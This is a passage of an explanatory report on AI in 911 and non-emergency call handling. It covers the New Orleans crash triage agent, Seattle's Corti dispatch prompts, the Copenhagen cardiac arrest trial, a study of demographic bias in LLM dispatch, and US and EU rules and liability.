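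The City of Fort Worth Department of Internal Audit's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) covered AI across the city government. It listed separating non-emergency calls from emergency calls among the uses of AI, but it reviewed policies and working practices and gave no error rate for the phone agent. The audit period ended in March 2025, more than eight months before the city announced the agent. The city's AI governance board first met in February 2026, two months after the announcement.

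Careful testing can find problems before they affect many callers. The Winnipeg Police Service (2025) closely monitored its agent for several months while running it a few hours a week, then moved to a few hours a day. Colorado Springs also had staff and Axon's teams monitor its tests, but the first ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on a Wednesday. A test at those hours shows little about how an agent handles drunk or frightened callers on a Saturday night.

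New Orleans has already had a privacy problem with outside software connected to 311. In early 2025, Wisdom's website FixNOLA sent messages to people who had reported problems through the city's ordinary 311 system. Wisdom told Verite News that a temporary bug had caused this, and later disconnected the site from 311. OPCD's voice agent is a separate project, but it was trained on three years of calls that probably include many names, addresses and phone numbers. OPCD has not said publicly whether it removed them.

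### The 2026 survey of 911 centers

More centers are adding voice agents. Police in Boulder, Colorado, chose an Axon agent called Ashley, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). The center serving Utah's Salt Lake Valley scheduled its agent's launch for December 4, 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

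The State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to *Survey*, an article by Carey (2026) published on December 3 by the trade news site EMS1. The figure covers every kind of AI, including both call transcription and voice agents. It also combines centers that rely on AI every day with centers that are only considering it, so the share with a working system must be below 42% unless no center is still at the trial stage.

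If the 740 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points either way. Who responded could affect the results much more. People interested in AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and a large center with ten respondents could count ten times unless the analysts corrected for that.

Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. They also broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers, although they were partly predicting the future of their own jobs. The routine tasks carry different risks, because a call-taker who reads a bad transcript can still hear the caller, but there may be no human listening when a voice agent misunderstands someone on a non-emergency line.

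## AI that listens to medical emergency calls in Seattle and Copenhagen

In Seattle, fire department dispatchers handle medical 911 calls while software from Corti, a Danish company, listens. The software sometimes displays a message suggesting that they transfer a patient to a nurse by phone instead of sending an ambulance right away. The department has used it on live calls since December 2023, according to Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, an investigation for The Seattle Times.

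Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said a message can appear because of the caller's words or "the pace, the tone, the tenor" of their speech, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. The dispatcher can follow or ignore the suggestion. The caller doesn't hear it and isn't told that software is listening.

### Where the nurse line leads

American Medical Response (AMR), which runs most of Seattle's basic ambulance service, also runs the nurse line, from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, set up a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber, or order an ambulance. When the line opened in 2022, Scoggins expected dispatchers to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year, according to the Seattle Fire Department (2022). That would be 5 to 7% of the 149,000 medical calls a year that Corti attributes to the department in *Seattle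 Fire Dept Triaging Accuracy*.

A transfer can greatly lengthen the wait for an ambulance. AMR normally has to meet the city's arrival times or face penalties, but in 2022 the department exempted ambulances that nurses order and stopped tracking them. That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her, although she called 911 back several times. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026. Corti's live prompts began the year after her call, so they can't have influenced it, but the exemption still applies to the patients they help select.

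### What changed when the prompts began

After signing a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019, Seattle first used the company's AI to check completed calls for questions that dispatchers should have asked. According to Corti, the department could previously review only 0.25% of its calls reliably, or about 370 a year. A mistake by the software at that stage could distort a dispatcher's review, but it couldn't affect the patient because the call was already over.

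After the live prompts began, dispatchers sent more people to the nurse line. In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the fire department's medical director, credited the technology with a 50% increase. The department told Beekman in May 2026 that the true figure was 32%. If the line had been receiving 8,000 calls a year, the low end of Scoggins's forecast, a 32% increase would mean about 2,560 more transfers. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, because the line was less than two years old when the prompts began.

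Transferring more patients to nurses is an improvement only if they are the right patients. To check that, the department would need to know how many of them later needed an ambulance and how long they waited for it. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard said the department had no figures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes for callers. Seattle pays Corti about $260,000 a year.

Sayre had originally hoped the prompts would also make dispatchers use the nurse line at similar rates, but he told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. This may be because the advice is optional. If dispatchers who already transfer many patients follow the prompts and more cautious ones ignore them, the gap between the two groups grows. Sayre still considered the system validated and wanted to turn it on for more serious calls. That would probably count as a new use of AI, and city policy requires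 staff to complete a racial equity review before any new use, according to The Urbanist.

### The dispute of 2026

The Seattle Times published its investigation on June 14, 2026. Two months after the newspaper began asking, the Seattle Fire Department had confirmed that it had neither told callers about the AI nor put it through a public review. The department's *2023 annual report* did mention that it had "launched an AI component to our dispatch system," so the claim in The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that "nobody was told" is slightly too strong. But the annual report described the purpose as routing calls more quickly, and few residents would have understood from this that software was listening to patients.

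A Seattle ordinance requires a review of certain surveillance technologies. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), written for the city auditor, reported that the department's CAD system, which recommends which crews to send, had gone through one. Corti's software, which analyzes what patients say, had not been assessed under the ordinance by June 2026. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, said he did not see how it could escape review.

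The department's main answer is that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Lombard also said that patients' confidential information was safe, and Corti said its contract bars it from using Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. Lombard promised that the department would be open about AI from then on, and said it was taking a planned note-taking tool for firefighters "through the whole city process." The 911 prompts were well past the pilot stage by August 31, the date of the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). The assessment covers a pilot called Corti Assistant, which may be the note-taking tool.

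On September 8, a City Council committee questioned fire officials. Scoggins said the department had a limited number of crews and a "rapidly rising call load," according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Councilmember Rob Saka approved of leaving the decision to dispatchers. Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, was more concerned about what happens after a transfer. He pointed out that the city doesn't track waits like Hogan's, so it can't know whether his was unusual. Scoggins replied that tracking them was up to AMR, since these patients are "now out of our system." He was willing to ask AMR for stricter terms, but the company had signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change.

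Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program, but gave no details. The program needs an evaluation more than anything else, but the independence of this one will depend on who carries it out, because Sayre is on the university's emergency medicine faculty.

In November, Beekman reported that a city technology officer had warned the fire department about the project in 2019. She knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a republished copy of the story. She recommended several precautions, including a plan for sharing details with the public, but the department seems to have acted on almost none of them. Her memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible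 sources of bias, and experts now want the department to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026).

The memo's concerns became more serious when the software moved from completed calls to live ones. An accent can cause speech recognition errors, and a disability can change the pace and tone that Scoggins mentioned. If the software has learned to associate a slow, flat voice with a minor problem, it could wrongly suggest the nurse line for a patient who always speaks that way. No published figures show whether this happens in Seattle. The department could check by comparing the rate of wrong prompts across different groups of callers.

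### The Copenhagen trial

Researchers in Copenhagen had already tested whether similar software helps dispatchers recognize cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient needs chest compressions within minutes. A dispatcher who recognizes the arrest can tell the caller how to give them. The trial, which Sayre co-authored, used a model from earlier Danish research on Corti's technology.

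*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports on the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a set threshold, a random number generator determined whether the software showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded it without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who heeded it had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

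Copenhagen's emergency medical service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but its servers were too small, so the software processed only 169,049. It flagged 5,847 calls, of which the researchers randomized 5,242. They then excluded 4,588, mostly because a national registry showed that the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. The exclusions also included repeat calls about the same patient and calls where someone had already started compressions. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

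| Outcome | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that dispatchers recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls with instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to confirm or rule out a gain in recognition of 2.6 percentage points, the difference observed. A gain of that size would mean one more recognized arrest for every 38 that the software flagged. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in recognition of about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The researchers had planned for a 10-point difference, which turned out to be impossible because dispatchers who saw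 no alert already recognized 90.5% of the arrests.

The result for speed is clearer. The alerts barely changed how quickly dispatchers recognized a cardiac arrest, even though the software recognized it about 20 seconds before they did, on average.

### Why good detection did not change what dispatchers did

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. But it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls, compared with 0.4% for dispatchers. Only about one call in 150 concerned a cardiac arrest, so even these low rates produce many false alarms, as the results show when scaled to 10,000 calls.

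| In 10,000 calls, about 66 of them arrests | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests detected | 51 | 56 |
| Arrests missed | 15 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 258 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 55.8% | 17.8% |

More than four in five alerts were wrong, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt them. Alerts were also rare. The center's dispatchers saw 2,581 in 16 months, about five a day among the whole staff, so each person had little chance to learn when to trust them.

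The timing suggests that dispatchers largely carried on with their own questions. They recognized the arrest an average of 20 seconds after seeing an alert, compared with 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared when it was hidden. A dispatcher who is already asking whether the patient is breathing may prefer to wait for the answer, particularly if the last few alerts were false.

In 22 calls, the dispatcher never recognized the cardiac arrest despite an alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained dispatchers more thoroughly to use the alerts, and that the software needed to produce fewer false alerts. They also noted that the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls. If the alerts taught dispatchers to recognize arrests better, they would also have done better on calls without alerts, and the trial would have understated the benefit.

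If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have caught all 54 cardiac arrests they missed in the two groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, 2.7% more than the service sent, or 28 extra runs for each additional cardiac arrest caught. A city with spare ambulances might accept this, but Seattle adopted its nurse line because it was short of crews.

The trial's accuracy results are now mainly of historical interest, because the software dates from 2018 and speech recognition has improved greatly since then. Its findings about dispatchers are more likely to still hold, because even with better software, a dispatcher has to decide whether to trust it in the middle of a stressful conversation.

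Seattle's later experience suggests that prompts can change behavior, although a rise in transfers without a comparison group is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. An alert in Copenhagen told dispatchers to send more help, while a prompt in Seattle suggests sending less, at least for the moment. Following Seattle's advice keeps an ambulance free, which may make it more attractive on a busy night. But a wrong prompt is also more dangerous in Seattle because it could leave a patient waiting, whereas a false alarm in Copenhagen sent an ambulance unnecessarily.

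Other developers are working on tools that give dispatchers broader advice. The 911 center in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, is testing Cora, an AI assistant that guides dispatchers through emergency calls, KIRO 7 reported. Cora's maker, Aurelian, also supplies the county's non-emergency voice agent.

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulated emergency calls with large language models playing both the caller and the dispatcher. Four physicians judged 100 of these cases and found that the simulated dispatcher contacted the right outside service in 94% and gave advice in 91%. Such a system could be useful for training staff, but the results are weak evidence about real emergencies, because a language model playing a frightened caller is probably easier to understand than a real one.

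### Eleven language models and the same call twice

One way to test the technology officer's concern about race is to change one detail of a call and see whether the software's answer changes. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 large language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, but not with Corti's software.

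The researchers wrote 15 pairs of 911 transcripts. In the pairs about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. In the pairs about religion, one version included a Muslim name or an item such as a hijab or turban. The pairs about gender swapped a man for a woman. Each model assigned every call one of five police priorities, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialized response). The test produced 19,800 answers across two versions of each call, two languages and 30 repetitions.

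The researchers measured bias by subtracting the average priority for one version from the average for the other. A difference of 1 means the detail moved the call a full level. They averaged the sizes of these differences, ignoring direction, to get the overall size of the bias.

In six of the pairs, violence was clearly in progress, and the average difference was only 0.015 of a level. In the other nine, such as a man loitering near a monument, the right priority was less obvious and the average difference was 0.207, roughly equivalent to moving one call in five by a full level. Religious details had the largest effect, at 0.193, followed by gender at 0.117 and race at 0.082. Gender had about twice as much effect in Mandarin Chinese as in English, while the reverse was true for race.

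The bias didn't always follow the expected stereotype. Calls about a Muslim-coded man who left a bag at a subway station received a higher priority on average, but calls about one who loitered near a monument received a lower one, mainly because of large shifts in a few models. When a caller reported being followed home at night, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.22 of a level in English. The caller is most likely to suffer from this, because the police might take longer to arrive.

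These were written transcripts, so they can't show how software handles an accent or an unusual tone of voice. They also concern police priorities, not medical ones. But if the same pattern holds for medical calls, Seattle's use is more vulnerable to it than Copenhagen's was. A patient who isn't breathing is a clear emergency, while deciding whether someone's dizziness can wait for a nurse takes the kind of judgment the models made least consistently.

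Human dispatchers also find unclear calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents that were in progress and 83% of those that were not. If software is biased on the calls that people are least certain about, a dispatcher may have trouble correcting the bias.

### How Seattle's design differs from the New Orleans tool

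Callers in Seattle talk to a person from the start, so someone may understand chest pain or a coded request for help even if the software misses it. In New Orleans, a caller near a crash may have to get past an automated question before reaching a person. But Seattle's software is involved far more often. It listens to all medical calls, about 400 a day according to Corti, while Carbyne counted about 39 events a day for the New Orleans tool.

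The New Orleans tool acts without a human, but it only listens for a "yes." Corti's software in Seattle has the harder task of judging how serious an illness sounds, and a dispatcher decides what to do with its advice.

If the New Orleans tool wrongly tells a caller they can hang up, the caller is the only person on the line who can catch the mistake. In Seattle, the dispatcher has heard the same conversation and can reject a bad prompt immediately. If the dispatcher accepts it, a nurse in Texas can still catch the error and order an ambulance, but the city then has no record of how long that ambulance takes to arrive.

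## Who sets the rules for AI on emergency lines

OPCD largely sets its own rules for AI. In the spring of 2026, Fasold knew of no city policy on AI use, according to the Times-Picayune story that Government Technology republished. Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, the computer scientists who direct Tulane University's Center for Community-Engaged Artificial Intelligence, didn't know of one either. OPCD did not explicitly tell callers when they were hearing AI, and it planned no announcement for the 311 agent. Culotta said it was up to the public to demand transparency and accountability, which is difficult when most people have never heard of the tool.

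### Who could stop or widen the tool

The state legislature created OPCD in 1982, and a board of commissioners governs it. Dr. Jennifer Avegno chairs the board, and Fasold reports to it at meetings. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 33:9103*, the general state law on communication districts, lets a parish government appoint seven commissioners, who can hire staff and consultants. OPCD's board may have a different makeup because the district has its own founding act.

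Fasold can probably expand the tool's use or switch it off on his own authority, though the board could presumably overrule him. It is unclear whether the board has ever voted on the tool.

The city's power over OPCD comes mainly from money. Richard CPAs' *Independent Auditor's Report* describes OPCD as a "component unit" of the city, an accounting term for a legally separate body whose finances a government is accountable for. The charge on phone lines would cover only about a fifth of the budget OPCD requested for 2026. The New Orleans City Council set aside $1 million in the city's 2026 budget for OPCD's overtime.

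By September 2025, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) and the city's chief administrative office had settled on a draft five-year agreement, according to OPCD's *Minutes* (2025). It still needed a sponsor on the City Council, so Fasold asked board members to speak to their contacts there. The Council could use an agreement like this to set conditions on AI, such as asking OPCD for a yearly count of errors or for notice before the tool starts answering a new kind of call.

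The Council would have less influence if OPCD raised more of its own money. In December 2024 the board discussed higher 911 fees, a share of the sales tax that tourists pay, and a property tax, according to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *Special board meeting minutes* (2025). Any of these could make call-takers' jobs more secure but would also make OPCD less answerable to elected officials.

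Criticism may not change much unless money or a court order backs it. OPCD, for example, still runs 311 despite the state Attorney General's 2019 opinion.

### OPCD's promise not to extend the tool

In the spring, Fasold said AI would never take real emergency calls. On August 7 he made a less absolute promise, that OPCD would not extend the tool to other 911 calls "until and unless we can ensure its functionality." Both can be true if he doesn't count a duplicate report of a fire as a real emergency call. But the August promise allows OPCD to expand the tool's use, and OPCD told Fox News that it has already run tests on other clusters of calls.

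OPCD has not publicly defined "functionality." A tool can work as designed and still fail a caller who misunderstands its question. The promise would be much stronger if OPCD set a maximum error rate and let an outside party judge whether the tool met it. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Safety* (2024), a white paper from the professional body British APCO, lists third-party review among the ways to build public confidence, but OPCD's published evidence so far comes from its own audit.

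The promise also covers only the triage tool. In the same statement, Fasold wrote that OPCD would continue to use AI to assist its staff "as appropriate," so software that listens to calls and advises call-takers, as in Seattle, would not break the promise.

Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center is concerned about this kind of gradual expansion. She told Northeastern Global News that agencies should avoid broadening surveillance and collect only the data they need, and she also warned about AI that handles 911 calls entirely. The crash tool probably adds little surveillance, since 911 centers already record their calls. A version for shootings might add more, because a caller who describes a gunman gives the software names, clothing details and perhaps a license plate.

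Each expansion of the AI's use could look reasonable by itself. After the AI has handled crash calls for three years, large fires would be an obvious next case, because they also produce many similar reports. A ban on any expansion could leave heart patients waiting behind callers who are all reporting the same fire. A safer policy would require a separate decision, with published test results, for each new type of call. Nothing currently seems to oblige OPCD to do that.

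### Rules and guidance in the United States

There seems to be no federal rule specifically about AI answering 911 calls, but federal agencies have published advice. CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, describes uses of AI in 911 centers and cites Jefferson County, Colorado, where an AI assistant handles up to 40% of calls to administrative lines. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) tells leaders to pursue the benefits while "safeguarding public trust."

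NTIA based its report on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, according to APCO International's *AI Resources for ECCs and Public Safety Telecommunicators*. Fasold joined an NTIA official on a panel about the project in July 2025, according to APCO's *Artificial Intelligence Integration in 9-1-1 Centers* (2025). People who run these systems know how they work day to day, so their advice is useful to other managers. But they are also likely to favor technology they chose themselves, and a caller who had a bad experience might have given NTIA a different view.

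Congress has shown some interest in AI and telecommunications, but not in the use of AI on emergency lines. On September 1, 2026, a House subcommittee advanced the AI for Secure Networks Act, a bill to study how AI affects the security of telecommunications networks, which would not regulate how 911 centers answer calls.

Several state bills come closer to the subject without reaching 911:

| Bill | What it would do | Why it would not cover the crash tool |
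|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | Give callers to customer service a human within 15 minutes of asking | Applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 2995 | Require businesses to disclose some uses of AI and offer a human during business hours | Applies to businesses dealing with consumers |
| Maryland House Bill 9 | Set up a 311 oversight board and define a "voicebot" that answers from agency-approved sources | Concerns non-emergency calls |

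The description of California's bill comes from Government Technology, that of Illinois's from a legislative tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), and that of Maryland's from the February 2026 text of the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 9* (2026). A general state law on government use of AI could still apply to a 911 center. Lawmakers could not copy the California bill for emergencies, because 15 minutes is far too long for a caller whose husband has collapsed.

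Professional bodies fill some of the gap with voluntary standards. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) has a general call-processing standard that covers answer times, opening questions and transfers, according to NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*. NENA does not seem to have published a separate standard for AI.

APCO International, the other main professional body, announced a standard in October 2025, titled *Best Practices for Artificial Intelligence Integration into the Emergency Communications Center*. It will cover training, cybersecurity, and ethical and legal questions, according to APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*. The working group had filled all its places, but APCO did not appear to have published the standard by late November 2026, three years after OPCD started using its tool.

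For now, the most relevant professional guidance may be a 2025 quality assurance standard that the two bodies developed together. It includes expanded guidance on AI and automation, according to APCO International's *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance*. A center could use the standard to plan its audits, but neither body can make a center publish the results.

APCO also has a stake in the technology. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with GovWorx, a software company, to put APCO's call-taking protocols into one of the company's products. A standard that discouraged centers from using AI could hurt its partner's sales, though that doesn't make APCO's advice wrong.

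Some useful practices come from the centers themselves. One speaker at APCO's 2025 AI summit described taking a tool away on certain days so that staff would keep their manual skills (APCO International, *APCO Hosts First AI Summit*). If a center chose those days at random, it could also compare results with and without the tool, a test New Orleans lacks.

### Who pays when a 911 call goes wrong

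If a mistake by the triage tool caused a death, OPCD would probably not have to pay damages in a Louisiana civil court unless it had been extremely careless.

The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 33:9108* exempts communication districts from civil damages for acts or omissions in providing 911 services, except for gross negligence or willful or wanton misconduct. The exemption covers the design, installation and operation of those services, and the law names OPCD. It does not distinguish between mistakes by call-takers and mistakes by software.

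The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Adams v. East Baton Rouge Parish* (2022) shows how much protection this gives. A 911 dispatcher tried several ways to restore a man's call but failed. A trial judge let the claim against the 911 district proceed, but the appeal court dismissed it. The court held that gross negligence requires an "entire," "utter," "complete," or "extreme" lack of care, and that the dispatcher's attempts ruled that out. One of the five judges dissented because he thought the degree of carelessness was a question for trial.

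Suppose the passenger with the broken wrist also has internal bleeding. He says "yes" to the automated voice, misses the request to stay on the line, and hangs up. His family could argue that the dispatcher in Baton Rouge at least tried to restore the call, while OPCD designed its tool so that nobody has to call him back. OPCD could point to its testing, its audit, and the automated request that injured callers stay on the line. OPCD would probably win under the standard in *Adams*.

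The family would have a better case if OPCD kept using the tool unchanged despite knowing that it had repeatedly lost injured callers. Cases from New Orleans go to a different appeals court, which might be more willing to send the question to trial, though it would apply the same statute.

Carbyne's legal protection is less certain. The law also protects "service providers," but a court would have to decide whether that term covers software suppliers or only phone companies. If Carbyne isn't protected, an injured caller might have a better chance of winning damages from it than from OPCD.

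Without legal protection, a 911 center would have to pay for every ordinary mistake and might have less money for call-takers. But the protection also weakens one of the usual incentives to find and fix errors, which makes public reporting more important.

### How the European Union would treat the tool

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, classes systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" (human beings) as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The same entry in the law covers AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical help, or decides who gets them first.

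High-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties. Suppliers must use training and test data that meet quality criteria, document how the system works, manage its quality, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. Public bodies that use such a system must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the group of systems that includes those for emergency calls. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, suppliers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

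The EU's AI Act does not cover New Orleans, because it applies to organizations in the EU and to those elsewhere whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A European emergency call center that bought the same tool would need to know whether the Act classifies it as high-risk. None of the European Commission's examples matches the tool exactly.

| Example in the draft guidelines | Status | Comparison with the crash tool |
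|---|---|---|
| Finds life-threatening emergencies among calls waiting in a queue and alerts a call-taker | High-risk | Also deals with waiting calls, but does not judge how serious they are |
| Listens with a call-taker for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | Speaks to the caller alone; Corti's software in Seattle is much closer |
| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | Not high-risk | Also recognizes words, but uses the answer to decide what happens next |
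| Gives a commander facts about casualties without evaluating them | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task | Also has a narrow task, but no human has to act on the result |

The crash tool seems to classify calls, since it separates those about a known crash from those that may be about something else. It is less clear whether it also "evaluates" them. The Commission doesn't settle whether both are necessary, since it writes "evaluate and classify" in one paragraph and "evaluate or classify" in another.

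If the tool falls under the clause, its supplier could claim the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but a regulator would probably still treat the tool as high-risk, because a wrong "yes" can end a call before any call-taker hears it. One question about one crash is certainly narrow, and the supplier could argue that a human decides whether to hang up. But that human is the caller, who has no training and may not know what others have already told 911. In the Commission's exempt examples, trained responders use the information to make their own decisions.

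This is a prediction about draft guidelines. They will not be binding even in final form, and the Commission has set no timetable for adopting them, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

High-risk status would address the lack of error figures for the New Orleans tool. The supplier would have to keep monitoring the tool's performance after the first three months and report serious incidents to a regulator. Residents might still not see the results, since a report to a regulator isn't necessarily public.

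### Whether to tell callers they are speaking to a machine

The best argument against adding a notice in New Orleans is that callers would learn nothing from it, since the automated voice is, as Government Technology put it, "obviously not human." The AI Act requires suppliers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious.

But someone who has just seen a crash may not recognize a synthetic voice as easily as a reporter would. Synthetic voices are also becoming more natural, so a software update could make a notice necessary even if OPCD hasn't changed its policy.

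A notice would also help callers protect themselves. A woman who sees flames may hang up when the tool tells her that 911 knows about the accident, but she has more reason to stay on the line if she knows that no human has heard her. Callers also need to know they used the tool before they can report its mistakes.

The extra time a notice takes is a weak objection. A two-second notice on 39 calls a day would take 78 seconds of callers' time, most of which they would spend waiting anyway, and it would take no call-taker's time.

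The risk of frightening callers into hanging up is more serious, particularly after the headlines of August 2026, but careful wording could reduce it. A greeting such as "This is New Orleans 911's automated line. If you need a person, stay on the line" gives callers the information they need without mentioning AI. OPCD could play this greeting to a random half of callers and compare how many in each group hang up before answering.

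Seattle's undisclosed software needs a different approach because a patient there is already speaking to a dispatcher, and explaining the software during the call could delay help. A public notice before anyone calls would avoid that delay and let residents object while there was still time to change the system.

OPCD's August 2026 explainer gives the tool's current rules, which its 2023 announcement does not. OPCD could keep that page up to date with the current radius, the types of calls covered and the latest error count. This would take little effort and would give reporters something to check before they write a headline.
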